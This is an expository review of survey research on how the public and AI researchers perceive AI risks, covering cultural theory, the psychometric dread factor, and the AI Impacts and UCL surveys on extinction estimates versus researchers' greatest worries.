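O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, applied Kahan's approach to AI in April and May 2021. They surveyed 3,524 American adults, recruited to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, and 425 students who had just completed a graduate AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. They call the students "experts", which overstates the group's expertise, because most already worked in computing but only about 12% worked directly on AI.

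Respondents answered four questions on individualism and four on egalitarianism, adapted from Kahan's scales. Other questions measured general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism", a distrust of new technology. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government. They also read a short summary of the benefits and concerns before considering particular uses of AI, such as predictive policing, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

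O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the public's answers. The student sample was too small for this analysis. In this model, demographic characteristics and the four values affected how much benefit people saw in AI, and all of these affected their support for using or governing it. They then refitted the model without the paths from the four values to the attitudes.

| Attitude to AI | Variance explained with the four values | Variance explained without them |
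|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| It will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| It should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| It should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate it | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Removing the values made little difference to the figure for using AI, because the reduced model could still predict it from perceived benefit. For the other attitudes, the values added 12 to 15 percentage points. That looks much better than Sjöberg's 5%, but only two of the four values, individualism and egalitarianism, come from cultural theory. One statement on the techno-scepticism scale was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Someone who agrees with that will probably have doubts about AI, whatever kind of society they prefer. Since O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed all four values together, the comparison doesn't show how much the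 two worldview scales contributed alone.

Some of the detailed results fit the theory. Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they tend to be of other technologies. Older and more conservative respondents were less supportive of AI in general, but more supportive of its use in policing and weapons. The theory predicts the same pattern among hierarchists, who worry about crime and foreign attack, though age and conservatism are only rough substitutes for a measure of hierarchy.

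The survey also roughly tested whether people who stand to gain from AI overrate it. On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did, and the benefit of self-driving cars 1.29 points higher. But they rated recommendation systems slightly lower than the public did, even though the industry has a large commercial interest in them. The students also differed from the public on almost every value and demographic trait, so their enthusiasm may have had little to do with their careers.

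### Why did egalitarians support AI?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that more egalitarian people generally supported AI more and expected to benefit more from it themselves. Among the public, this was true even of AI weapons. The theory predicts the opposite, because egalitarians are supposed to distrust the technologies of large, unequal organisations, and large companies build much of the world's AI. In earlier research, egalitarians had also tended to be sceptical of new technologies.

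O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automation to weaken hierarchies they disliked. For example, a job applicant who has faced prejudiced managers might prefer to be assessed by software that isn't shown her face. AI ethics researchers would warn her that the software may have learned the same prejudice from past decisions. If this explanation is right, people who share egalitarian values could still disagree about AI because they have different beliefs about how it works.

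The result may also depend on the model's control for techno-scepticism, which means that it estimates the effect of egalitarianism among people who are equally sceptical of technology. The techno-scepticism scale includes the view that new technologies are more about profits than about improving people's lives, which is a very egalitarian complaint. If egalitarian values make people suspicious of technology companies, much of that suspicion counts as techno-scepticism, and the remaining effect of egalitarianism could look favourable to AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the worldviews may cause techno-scepticism.

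A plainer possible explanation is that some people agree with almost any statement. The final questions on egalitarianism and individualism were all positively worded because an early trial that mixed positive and negative wording had produced unreliable scales. A respondent who habitually agreed would score high on both and might also approve of AI, including AI weapons. This could help explain why both worldviews predicted greater personal benefit from AI. However, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found only minor differences when they repeated their analysis without the least attentive respondents, so careless agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

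Egalitarians may no longer feel this way. The survey took place about eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT and introduced AI as technology for recognising faces in photos, diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam, running factories and predicting purchases. Since then, public debate has connected AI much more closely with a few powerful companies, threats to jobs and the use of artists' work without permission. If cultural theory is right, egalitarians should have become more hostile as it became easier to see AI as a product of concentrated power. Two newer studies looked at politics and AI, but neither used an egalitarianism scale, so they can't show whether the 2021 result has persisted or reversed.

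### Newer evidence on gender and ideology

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), Rafe, Baitullah and Das analysed answers from 5,255 American adults to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. They used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. The questions covered six harms (bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, job losses and weaker human connection), as well as trust in AI, excitement about it and views on regulation.

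Adults fell into four groups. About 29% were extremely concerned about nearly every harm, 43% were very concerned, and 18% were somewhat concerned. The remaining 11% gave mixed answers, but were the least worried and the most excited about AI.

Gender was the best predictor of belonging to the least worried group. Men's odds of being in that group rather than the largest one were about twice women's. Men were not clearly less likely than women to be in the most alarmed group. The racial differences only partly resembled the white male effect. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in the most alarmed group, but Hispanic respondents had 64% higher odds of being in the least worried one.

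Politics mattered less, and its effects conflicted. More liberal people were slightly more likely to be extremely alarmed, but so were Republicans compared with Democrats. Together, the demographic and political characteristics barely helped predict which group someone belonged to. The model's pseudo-R², a loose counterpart of variance explained for this kind of prediction, was 0.025, which is close to zero.

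Rafe and colleagues nevertheless cite another result as support for cultural theory. The people most alarmed about AI also gave the most serious ratings to speeding, drunk driving and four other road hazards, which they take to suggest that a worldview lies behind both fears. But they did not measure worldview, and cultural theory predicts that people will fear some dangers more and others less. People who worry more about everything, from identity theft to cyclists' safety, do not fit that pattern. They may simply be anxious, or tend to choose the strongest answer on any scale.

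The four groups also differ much more in how worried they are than in which harms worry them most, so comparing them reveals little about why people rank risks differently. All six harms were ones that existing AI systems could already cause. The survey included no question about extinction or loss of control, so it could not have found a group that put catastrophe first.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal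 if it promoted safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg measured left-right ideology with questions about equal incomes, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which partly overlap with Kahan's scales. Ideology did not predict general support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right, but found only modest differences. People who saw AI as risky supported regulation more and were more likely to put safety before innovation. Support for regulation did not differ significantly between men and women.

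Lundgren and Tallberg's study is good evidence that ordinary political ideology has little influence on preferences about AI regulation, but weaker evidence about worldview. A single left-right scale can put hierarchists and individualists together on the right, although cultural theory expects them to want different things from government. The study's analysis of general support for regulation also compares people who see AI as equally risky, which would hide any effect worldview has by changing how risky AI seems. This matters less, because ideology still made little difference when Lundgren and Tallberg compared the proposals chosen by people on the left and right without that adjustment.

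### From the public to two expert communities

All three surveys about AI sampled the public or students, so they can't show what divides the AI ethics and AI safety communities. The students in O'Shaughnessy's survey were more egalitarian and less individualistic than the public. If people in both communities resemble those students, worldview could distinguish both communities from the public but not from each other.

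Worldview might still distinguish the two communities well, even though it predicts little among the public. Very few people make a career of studying AI's harms, and a small difference in average values can become large among those who care enough to do so. Knowledge also complicates the link between values and opinions about AI. In the 2021 survey, egalitarian values went with greater support for AI weapons among the public but less support among the students.

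The questions are as much of a problem as the samples. An AI ethics researcher thinking of biased software and an AI safety researcher thinking of human extinction could give identical answers to the 2021 questionnaire, both strongly agreeing that AI needs careful management and government regulation. No one could tell from those answers which danger either researcher put first.

A direct test would give Kahan's scales to members of both communities and ask them about each part of their rankings separately. Worldview might predict how much weight people give to different victims but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. If so, cultural theory would explain only part of the difference in rankings. The test should also account for where people work. Marris and colleagues recruited some of their respondents through organisations that differed in grid and group, including the Scouts and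 the Chamber of Commerce. Researchers could do the same with university departments, AI companies and campaign groups from both communities, and compare people within and between organisations.

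## Dread and familiarity: how the qualities of a hazard shape fear of it

In the Norwich survey, the qualities people saw in a hazard predicted their fear of it far better than their worldviews did. Such ratings come from the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few factors behind the ratings. The American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed it with colleagues in the 1970s. Applied to AI, it suggests that a takeover by machines has nearly every quality that makes a hazard frightening, while a biased hiring tool has only some of them. This may well explain why takeover frightens people in general, but it does much less to explain why only one of the two communities ranks it first.

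### Nine ratings, two factors

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how League of Women Voters members, students, members of a business club and professional risk assessors judged risk. Each person ranked 30 activities and technologies, including motorcycles, surgery and nuclear power, from least to most risky. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times the risk.

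They also rated the 30 items on nine qualities. Three concerned the people at risk: whether they took the risk voluntarily, understood it and could control it. Three concerned the harm: whether it was immediate or delayed, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The other three were whether the risk was new, whether scientists understood it, and whether people could think about it calmly or dreaded it.

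Many of these ratings went together. For example, people usually judged the risks they took voluntarily to be well understood and controllable too. Factor analysis looks for such overlaps. It starts from the correlation between each pair of qualities across the 30 hazards, then finds a few underlying scores that can roughly reproduce all the ratings. With two factors, D and U, and every rating measured from the average for that quality, the approximation is:

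rating of a hazard on a quality ≈ (a × the hazard's D score) + (b × the hazard's U score)

The numbers a and b are the quality's "loadings", which measure how closely it follows each factor. If "kills large numbers at once" had loadings of 0.9 and 0.1, a hazard with a D score of 2 and a U score of 1 would have a predicted rating of 1.9. Researchers name each factor themselves, based on which qualities have high loadings on it.

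Slovic and his colleagues found the same two factors in all four groups. The dread factor combines qualities such as catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable, and the unknown factor combines qualities such as new, unobservable and delayed. On a map that Slovic published in 1987, nuclear reactor accidents were high on both factors, while bicycle accidents were low on both because everyone understands them and they rarely kill more than one person.

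### Why experts feared nuclear power less

The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items. The business club ranked it eighth, and the professional risk assessors thought it much safer than the other groups did. But the experts didn't see it as less dreadful. All four groups gave similar average ratings on the nine qualities, and nuclear power was at or near the bad extreme on every one.

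For League members and students, ratings of dread and lethality, together with their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted risk judgements almost perfectly. The experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, but followed the annual number of deaths so closely that Slovic and his colleagues concluded that experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing.

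Much of the disagreement about nuclear power came from expectations of disaster. Slovic and his colleagues asked people how many times more deaths a disastrous year would bring than an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of the answers implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the same period, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. It put the odds against such an accident in the following year at about two million to one.

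Each AI community could claim to resemble the experts more than the frightened public. AI ethics researchers, like the risk assessors, give great weight to countable harm. AI safety researchers can reply that they too are estimating deaths.

### Where AI hazards would fall

The table below places five AI hazards on the two factors. These placements are inferences from the nine qualities, not measurements.

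| Hazard | Dread | Unknown | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Very high | Very high | Could kill everyone, and nobody could control it; no recorded cases |
| AI-aided pandemic | Very high | Medium | Fatal and hard to escape; people know epidemics, but not ones that AI helped to cause |
| Surveillance | Medium | Medium | Involuntary and affects whole populations, but seldom fatal; hard to notice, though spying is old |
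| Biased hiring | Medium | Medium | Applicants cannot control it, but it is not fatal; they rarely see it, though researchers have documented it |
| Job loss | Low to medium | Low | Could affect many people at once, but seldom kills; everyone understands unemployment |

AI takeover scores highest on dread, but present harms score higher than their low death tolls might suggest. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, measured dread with five questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. A job applicant might rate biased hiring software 7 for being involuntary, 6 for being uncontrollable, 6 for the number of people exposed, 4 for being terrifying and 1 for being fatal. Her average would be 4.8, slightly higher than the average for malware, the hazard that the Italian workers in their survey dreaded most.

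Slovic's 1987 version of the dread factor also included an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. This quality fits the AI ethics community's concerns particularly well, since biased software is unfair by definition. Extinction would affect everyone, though a few companies might profit greatly beforehand. So the dread factor does not automatically favour the AI safety community's priorities, and a researcher could raise or lower the dread ratings of present harms by choosing different qualities.

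The two factors are also less stable than they appear on the map. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each, using nine standard qualities. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences always grouped together, as the theory predicts. But for half of these hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Those two are among the qualities on which biased hiring and surveillance score highest. If they form a separate factor for AI hazards too, a two-factor map would hide much of what makes the present harms objectionable.

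*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) found a related problem in a much larger set of 1,004 risks, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. One factor, resembling dread, explained far more of the variation than any other, while the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness, which is supposed to belong to the unknown factor, was at least as closely related to the dread-like one. The "unknown" column in the table is therefore less well supported than the "dread" column, even if every individual placement is correct.

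### AI among other digital threats

In April 2025, Carbone and colleagues surveyed 300 Italian workers, roughly half of them in information technology (IT), about seven digital threats. One was generative AI, which they described as software such as ChatGPT that creates text, images and videos. This is a much milder hazard than takeover.

Generative AI was the least familiar of the seven, scoring 4.50 out of 7 on the unknown factor, against 3.56 for the next highest, sharing information on social media. Its dread score of 4.39 was above the midpoint of the scale but lower than the scores for malware, identity theft and stolen credentials. People rated its overall risk at only 3.94, well below phishing at 6.14 and above only ordinary internet browsing.

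Unfamiliarity evidently didn't make AI seem very risky. Carbone and colleagues found the same when they compared individuals. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also tended to think it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, or 22% of the variance. How unknown they found it had almost no correlation with how risky they thought it was (−0.05).

Carbone and colleagues also sorted the workers into four groups by their ratings. One group strongly dreaded most threats but felt it understood them, and nearly four-fifths of its members worked in IT. Another group had the highest scores for both dread and unfamiliarity. But all four groups found generative AI the least familiar threat and dreaded it less than malware. As in the Pew survey of American adults, the groups differed more in how worried they were than in which threats worried them most.

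### Seventy-one AI scenarios

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covered hazards closer to the dispute. The researchers surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and whether it would be good or bad. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

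On average, the experts saw less risk than the public did, at 19 against 35. The difference is statistically clear but small. By a calculation from the published test, whether someone was an expert accounts for about 2% of the variance in people's average risk ratings. The averages also hide very different results for particular statements:

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Risk, experts | Risk, public | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public |
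|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | 31 | 42 | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 44 | 57 | −24 | 18 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 38 | 67 | 13 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 56 | 58 | 55 | 25 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 62 | 46 | 71 | 55 |
| supervises our private life | 65 | 67 | 61 | 56 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | 57 | 46 |

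The experts were less worried than the public about extinction and loss of control, but more worried about bias and surveillance in public. The averages alone give the wrong impression about bias and surveillance. But only about 25 experts saw each statement, so the expert scores for individual statements are imprecise, and even the 24-point gap on bias could be partly due to chance.

The public rated AI that makes hiring decisions or watches people's private lives as riskier than AI that destroys humanity. If dread alone determined perceived risk, extinction should have been at or near the top for both experts and the public. Across all 71 statements, perceived risk had almost no relation to perceived likelihood in either group, so the public's lower rating of extinction is hard to explain by people thinking it unlikely.

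Respondents may not have taken the statements literally. When asked how good or bad each development would be if it came true, both groups rated criminals misusing AI more negatively than AI destroying humanity. Few of them would probably defend that order on reflection. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of short statements capture emotional reactions more than careful judgement. Such ratings are a reasonable way to study first impressions, but the AI ethics and AI safety communities have had years to think about their priorities.

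The public's answers differed again on policy. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reported that 45% of the same 1,100 Germans chose human control and supervision as the main aim for governing AI, while 5% chose diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Those who chose human control may not have had AI safety in mind, since the phrase could just as easily mean a bank employee checking an automated loan decision. Respondents could also choose only one aim, so someone who cared a great deal about both would have been counted as caring about one.

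### Differences between hazards and differences between people

The psychometric factors were designed to explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles. They may not explain at all why the two groups in the AI dispute disagree about the same hazards. The invented ratings below, on scales from 1 to 7, show how the factors can fail to explain such a disagreement.

| Hazard | Dread, Leila | Dread, Jonas | Average dread | Risk, Leila | Risk, Jonas | Average risk |
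|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle accidents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Biased hiring | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| AI takeover | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

In the averaged ratings, every three extra points of dread go with two extra points of risk, so dread explains 100% of the variance between hazards. But Leila thinks biased hiring is the greatest risk and Jonas thinks takeover is. Dread explains none of their disagreement, because they gave the same dread ratings.

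Leila may think takeover is very unlikely, or she may give more weight to people who are already disadvantaged. Neither judgement is among the nine qualities, which mostly describe what a hazard is like, not how probable it is. A person can find a machine takeover horrifying and still rank it last. *Rating the Risks* gives a real example, in which experts and the public agreed about how dreadful nuclear power was but disagreed about how risky it was.

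In the surveys about AI and digital threats, too, perceived qualities explain more of the variance between threats or scenarios than between people. Dread accounts for about 56% of the variance in risk between Carbone and colleagues' seven threats, calculated from the average for each, although seven is too few for a precise figure. Among the people rating any one threat, it accounts for between 7% and 22%. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, perceived risk and benefit explained 92% of the variance in how positively the experts saw different scenarios, but 55% of the variance in how positively different experts saw AI. For the public, the gap was smaller, at 96% and 82%.

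### Sjöberg's criticism

This gap is central to Sjöberg's case against the psychometric paradigm. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, he wrote that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in perceived risk. He attributed its reputation for explaining much more to a "statistical illusion", created by averaging everyone's ratings before analysing them. This is a serious objection to using dread to explain individuals' perceptions of risk, though 20% is still four times the figure he gave for cultural theory.

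Sjöberg also thought the paradigm had left out important qualities. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) reported that adding a factor for how unnatural a risk seems improved the model considerably. He later argued that novelty matters little, and that repeating a misleading method does not make its results valid. The Italian data on generative AI support him on novelty.

However, Sjöberg's 20% does not refute what Slovic and his colleagues found. They wanted to know why people consider some hazards riskier than others, and average ratings are suitable data for that question. Using newer and much larger samples, Hussain and colleagues found that the nine qualities explained 82% of the variance in the average riskiness of their 1,004 risks. That is an impressive result, but it does not explain why two people disagree about a risk.

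Slovic did not treat the qualities of hazards as a complete theory of why people differ. His 1996 study of nuclear power with Peters relied on worldviews and emotional images, and it came before most of Sjöberg's criticism, so it was not an answer to him. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, noted that early researchers in the tradition had seemed to assume that qualities such as dread belonged to the hazards themselves. If people see different qualities in the same hazard, those differences might help to explain why they disagree about its risk.

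Dread probably explains part of why people disagree about a hazard, but much less than the famous map suggests. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) pointed out that most critics had both stopped averaging people's ratings and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Either change could have produced the weaker results. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the usual factors explained more about individuals than researchers had expected, and suggested that they might also account for some differences between people. The Norwich figure of up to 50% points the same way.

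### How dread could still divide the two communities

Dread could explain the two communities' rankings in a few ways, each with a different prediction. One possibility is that the communities see different qualities in the same hazard. An AI ethics researcher who has interviewed people wrongly arrested because of facial recognition may dread surveillance more than a safety researcher does. If so, the two communities should give the same hazards different dread ratings, and each person's ratings should predict which hazard that person ranks first.

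Alternatively, the two communities might agree about the qualities but give them different weight, as the experts and the public did with nuclear power. Dread would then help describe their disagreement, but we would still need to explain why one community gives it more weight. One possible reason is training. The risk assessors of the 1970s had learned to count deaths, while people who study discrimination learn to ask who is harmed and whether those people had a choice.

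Dread might also work indirectly, by making a catastrophe seem more probable. This version would be the most useful to critics of AI safety, because they could then attribute high estimates of the risk to fear. Brauner and colleagues' data offer only weak support for it. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to think the scenarios more likely, but the correlation was only 0.21, or about 4% of the variance. Among the experts it was 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Both figures combine frightening scenarios with pleasant ones, so they test the idea only roughly. Even a stronger correlation would not show that dread raises estimates of probability, because people who have concluded that a disaster is likely have good reason to dread it.

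## What surveys of AI researchers show about their worries

The experts in Brauner and colleagues' survey rated hazards one at a time, so they never had to say which came first. In 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name their single greatest worry, and the answers favoured neither community, with only 3.4% naming existential risk and 4.5% naming bias. Respondents seem much more concerned about extinction in surveys where they estimate probabilities, with a typical estimate of 5%. The same people could have given both sets of answers, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something else.

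### One worry each

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers who had written AI papers in an online preprint archive. The team emailed 99,516 researchers, kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, giving each reply up to three, so the percentages overlap.

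No single worry dominated. The most common was malicious use (10.6% of respondents), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Fewer respondents cited bias (4.5%), privacy (4.0%), "alignment and control" (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%, about 126 people).

O'Donovan and colleagues call the figure for existential risk, 3.4%, a "corrective" to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people deploy it. But bias scored only 4.5%, so if the existential risk figure counts against the AI safety community's priorities, the bias figure counts almost as much against the AI ethics community's.

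The order also depends on how finely the team divided each subject. The AI safety community would treat extinction, alignment, advanced AI and human disempowerment as parts of one problem, but they are four separate categories in the results. The AI ethics community's concerns are spread over even more. Adding related categories together gives a different picture:

| Combined worry | Categories included | Sum of shares |
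|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI and loss of control | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, disempowerment | 10.4% |
| Discrimination, privacy and corporate power | Bias, privacy, power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development, tech companies | 21.5% |
| How people use AI | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% |

These sums are slightly too high because some replies count more than once. O'Donovan and colleagues give a figure of nearly 25% for the last group without double counting. Even so, worry about advanced AI would rise from the middle of the original list to about the level of malicious use, which tops the list. The AI ethics total is twice as large and would reach 28.6% if it included jobs.

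Some replies could also have fit other categories. In the team's example of malicious use, the respondent mentions armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations" and says they are not worried about a rogue superintelligence. An AI ethics researcher might reasonably count that as a worry about corporate power. Another respondent warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks, is coming before "we are ready in terms of safety". That reply was filed under "safety", a category for unspecified fears, which is not in the table. Karanam says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she sorted most of the replies herself, and acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgement. She also notes that few of the people who worried about misuse specified who would misuse AI, or how.

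Expectations about the technology made a larger difference than the overall figures suggest. Among respondents who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. This fits the idea that the communities rank risks differently partly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. However, people who thought AGI inevitable were also more worried about privacy and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting powerful AI evidently doesn't make someone a typical member of the AI safety community.

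Among women, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men. According to Karanam, university and industry researchers named existential risk at about the same rate.

### How the question changes the ranking

The UCL team also gave respondents a list of possible harms and let them choose several. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. In the open question, 8.8% had named misinformation. Similarly, only 3.8% named inequality as their main worry, but a large majority agreed, when asked, that AI's harms would fall more heavily on some people than on others.

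So people may still take a danger seriously even if it scores low in the open question. In a separate 2023 survey, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For every scenario, at least a third of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Asking researchers for the probability of an outcome is different from asking what worries them most. Priya, a hypothetical researcher, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. She is also nearly certain that criminals will use AI to defraud millions of people within the next few years, and her own parents have already lost money this way. She would answer "misuse" to a survey that asks for her greatest worry and "5%" to one that asks for the probability of extinction.

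Priya has not contradicted herself, because nobody asked her to rank dangers by expected deaths. By that measure, extinction would come first by a huge margin, since a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. She may have named the danger she thinks about most often, expects soonest, or believes somebody could prevent. Her colleague Daniel puts the chance of extinction at only 1% but names it as his greatest worry, because it is the only outcome nobody could recover from.

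Suppose 100 AI researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, and three of them name it as their greatest worry. One newspaper could accurately report that AI researchers see a 1-in-20 chance of extinction, and another could report just as accurately that only 3% of them call it their greatest worry.

### Where the 5% comes from

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, from the 2024 survey, and its subtitle summarizes them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and most of the debate about method concerns that one.

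The best-known question in 2023 asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large figures, so neither number describes a consensus. For example, five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 50% would produce the same median and mean.

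AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in both 2016 and 2022. But another research group, Zhang and colleagues, got a median of 2% from a similar question.

Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One mentioned AI advances in general, another added a 100-year limit, and the third asked about extinction caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third. Yet losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. No individual was inconsistent, since each saw only one version, but describing a specific cause apparently made extinction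 seem more likely.

Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect in a 2023 study, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses. They gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A change of that size would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into close to 1 in 20 million.

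Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean a tiny chance. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of these answers were misunderstandings. Her argument is fairly convincing for the people who gave high figures, but weaker for those who gave exactly 5%, which may be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but not impossible". The median was 5% even among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

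### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it.

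AI Impacts replies that the survey covered much more than extinction. Half the respondents were asked about everyday dangers, including misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few left in protest at a later question.

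Dietterich's refusal still illustrates a real problem. If people who reject the premise don't respond, the remaining answers will exaggerate concern. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had reasons connected with their opinions, though she thinks this is unlikely. Suppose it is true, that all these people would have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents would have answered like the actual respondents. The people answering 0% for this reason would make up roughly 1,700 of the 20,000 or so invited, and the median for everyone invited would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that answer is also 5%, so the median would not change. It could fall if the other non-respondents were less worried too.

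Enthusiasts for AI safety can't account for the result either. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Self-selection can have much larger effects in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began. The paper adapted its question from the AI Impacts survey, but changes to the wording and the two-year gap may also have raised the figure.

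AI Impacts got responses from 15% of the people it contacted, partly by paying respondents $50. The UCL team paid nothing and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed came from 4.3% of the people it invited. The AI Impacts survey is clearly stronger on response rate, although a low rate does not by itself show that a sample is biased.

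Another worry is that AI Impacts might shape its results to please its funders. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, that much of it goes on payments meant to make the sample more representative, and that it would be peculiar to spend about $100,000 reducing a bias and then introduce it deliberately. This answers a charge of dishonesty well, but researchers can also favour a conclusion without noticing, and people who take extinction seriously are more likely to ask about it. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar point when they describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk, but their own choice of question also suited their outlook. Their paper calls existential risks "speculative" in its introduction, before presenting any results, and ends by urging policymakers to concentrate on existing concerns.

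O'Donovan and colleagues also object to treating AI researchers as forecasters. Grace largely agrees that the researchers' forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the reassuring belief that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. The data support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that the chance of extinction is about 5%.

AI Impacts also admits that combining extinction with "severe disempowerment" makes it harder to tell what respondents fear. Some respondents wrote in about other disasters. Grace says AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about problems other than extinction, which is close to the UCL team's view.

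### Tools, agents and unfamiliar words

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents said how much they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI and how well they knew certain technical terms.

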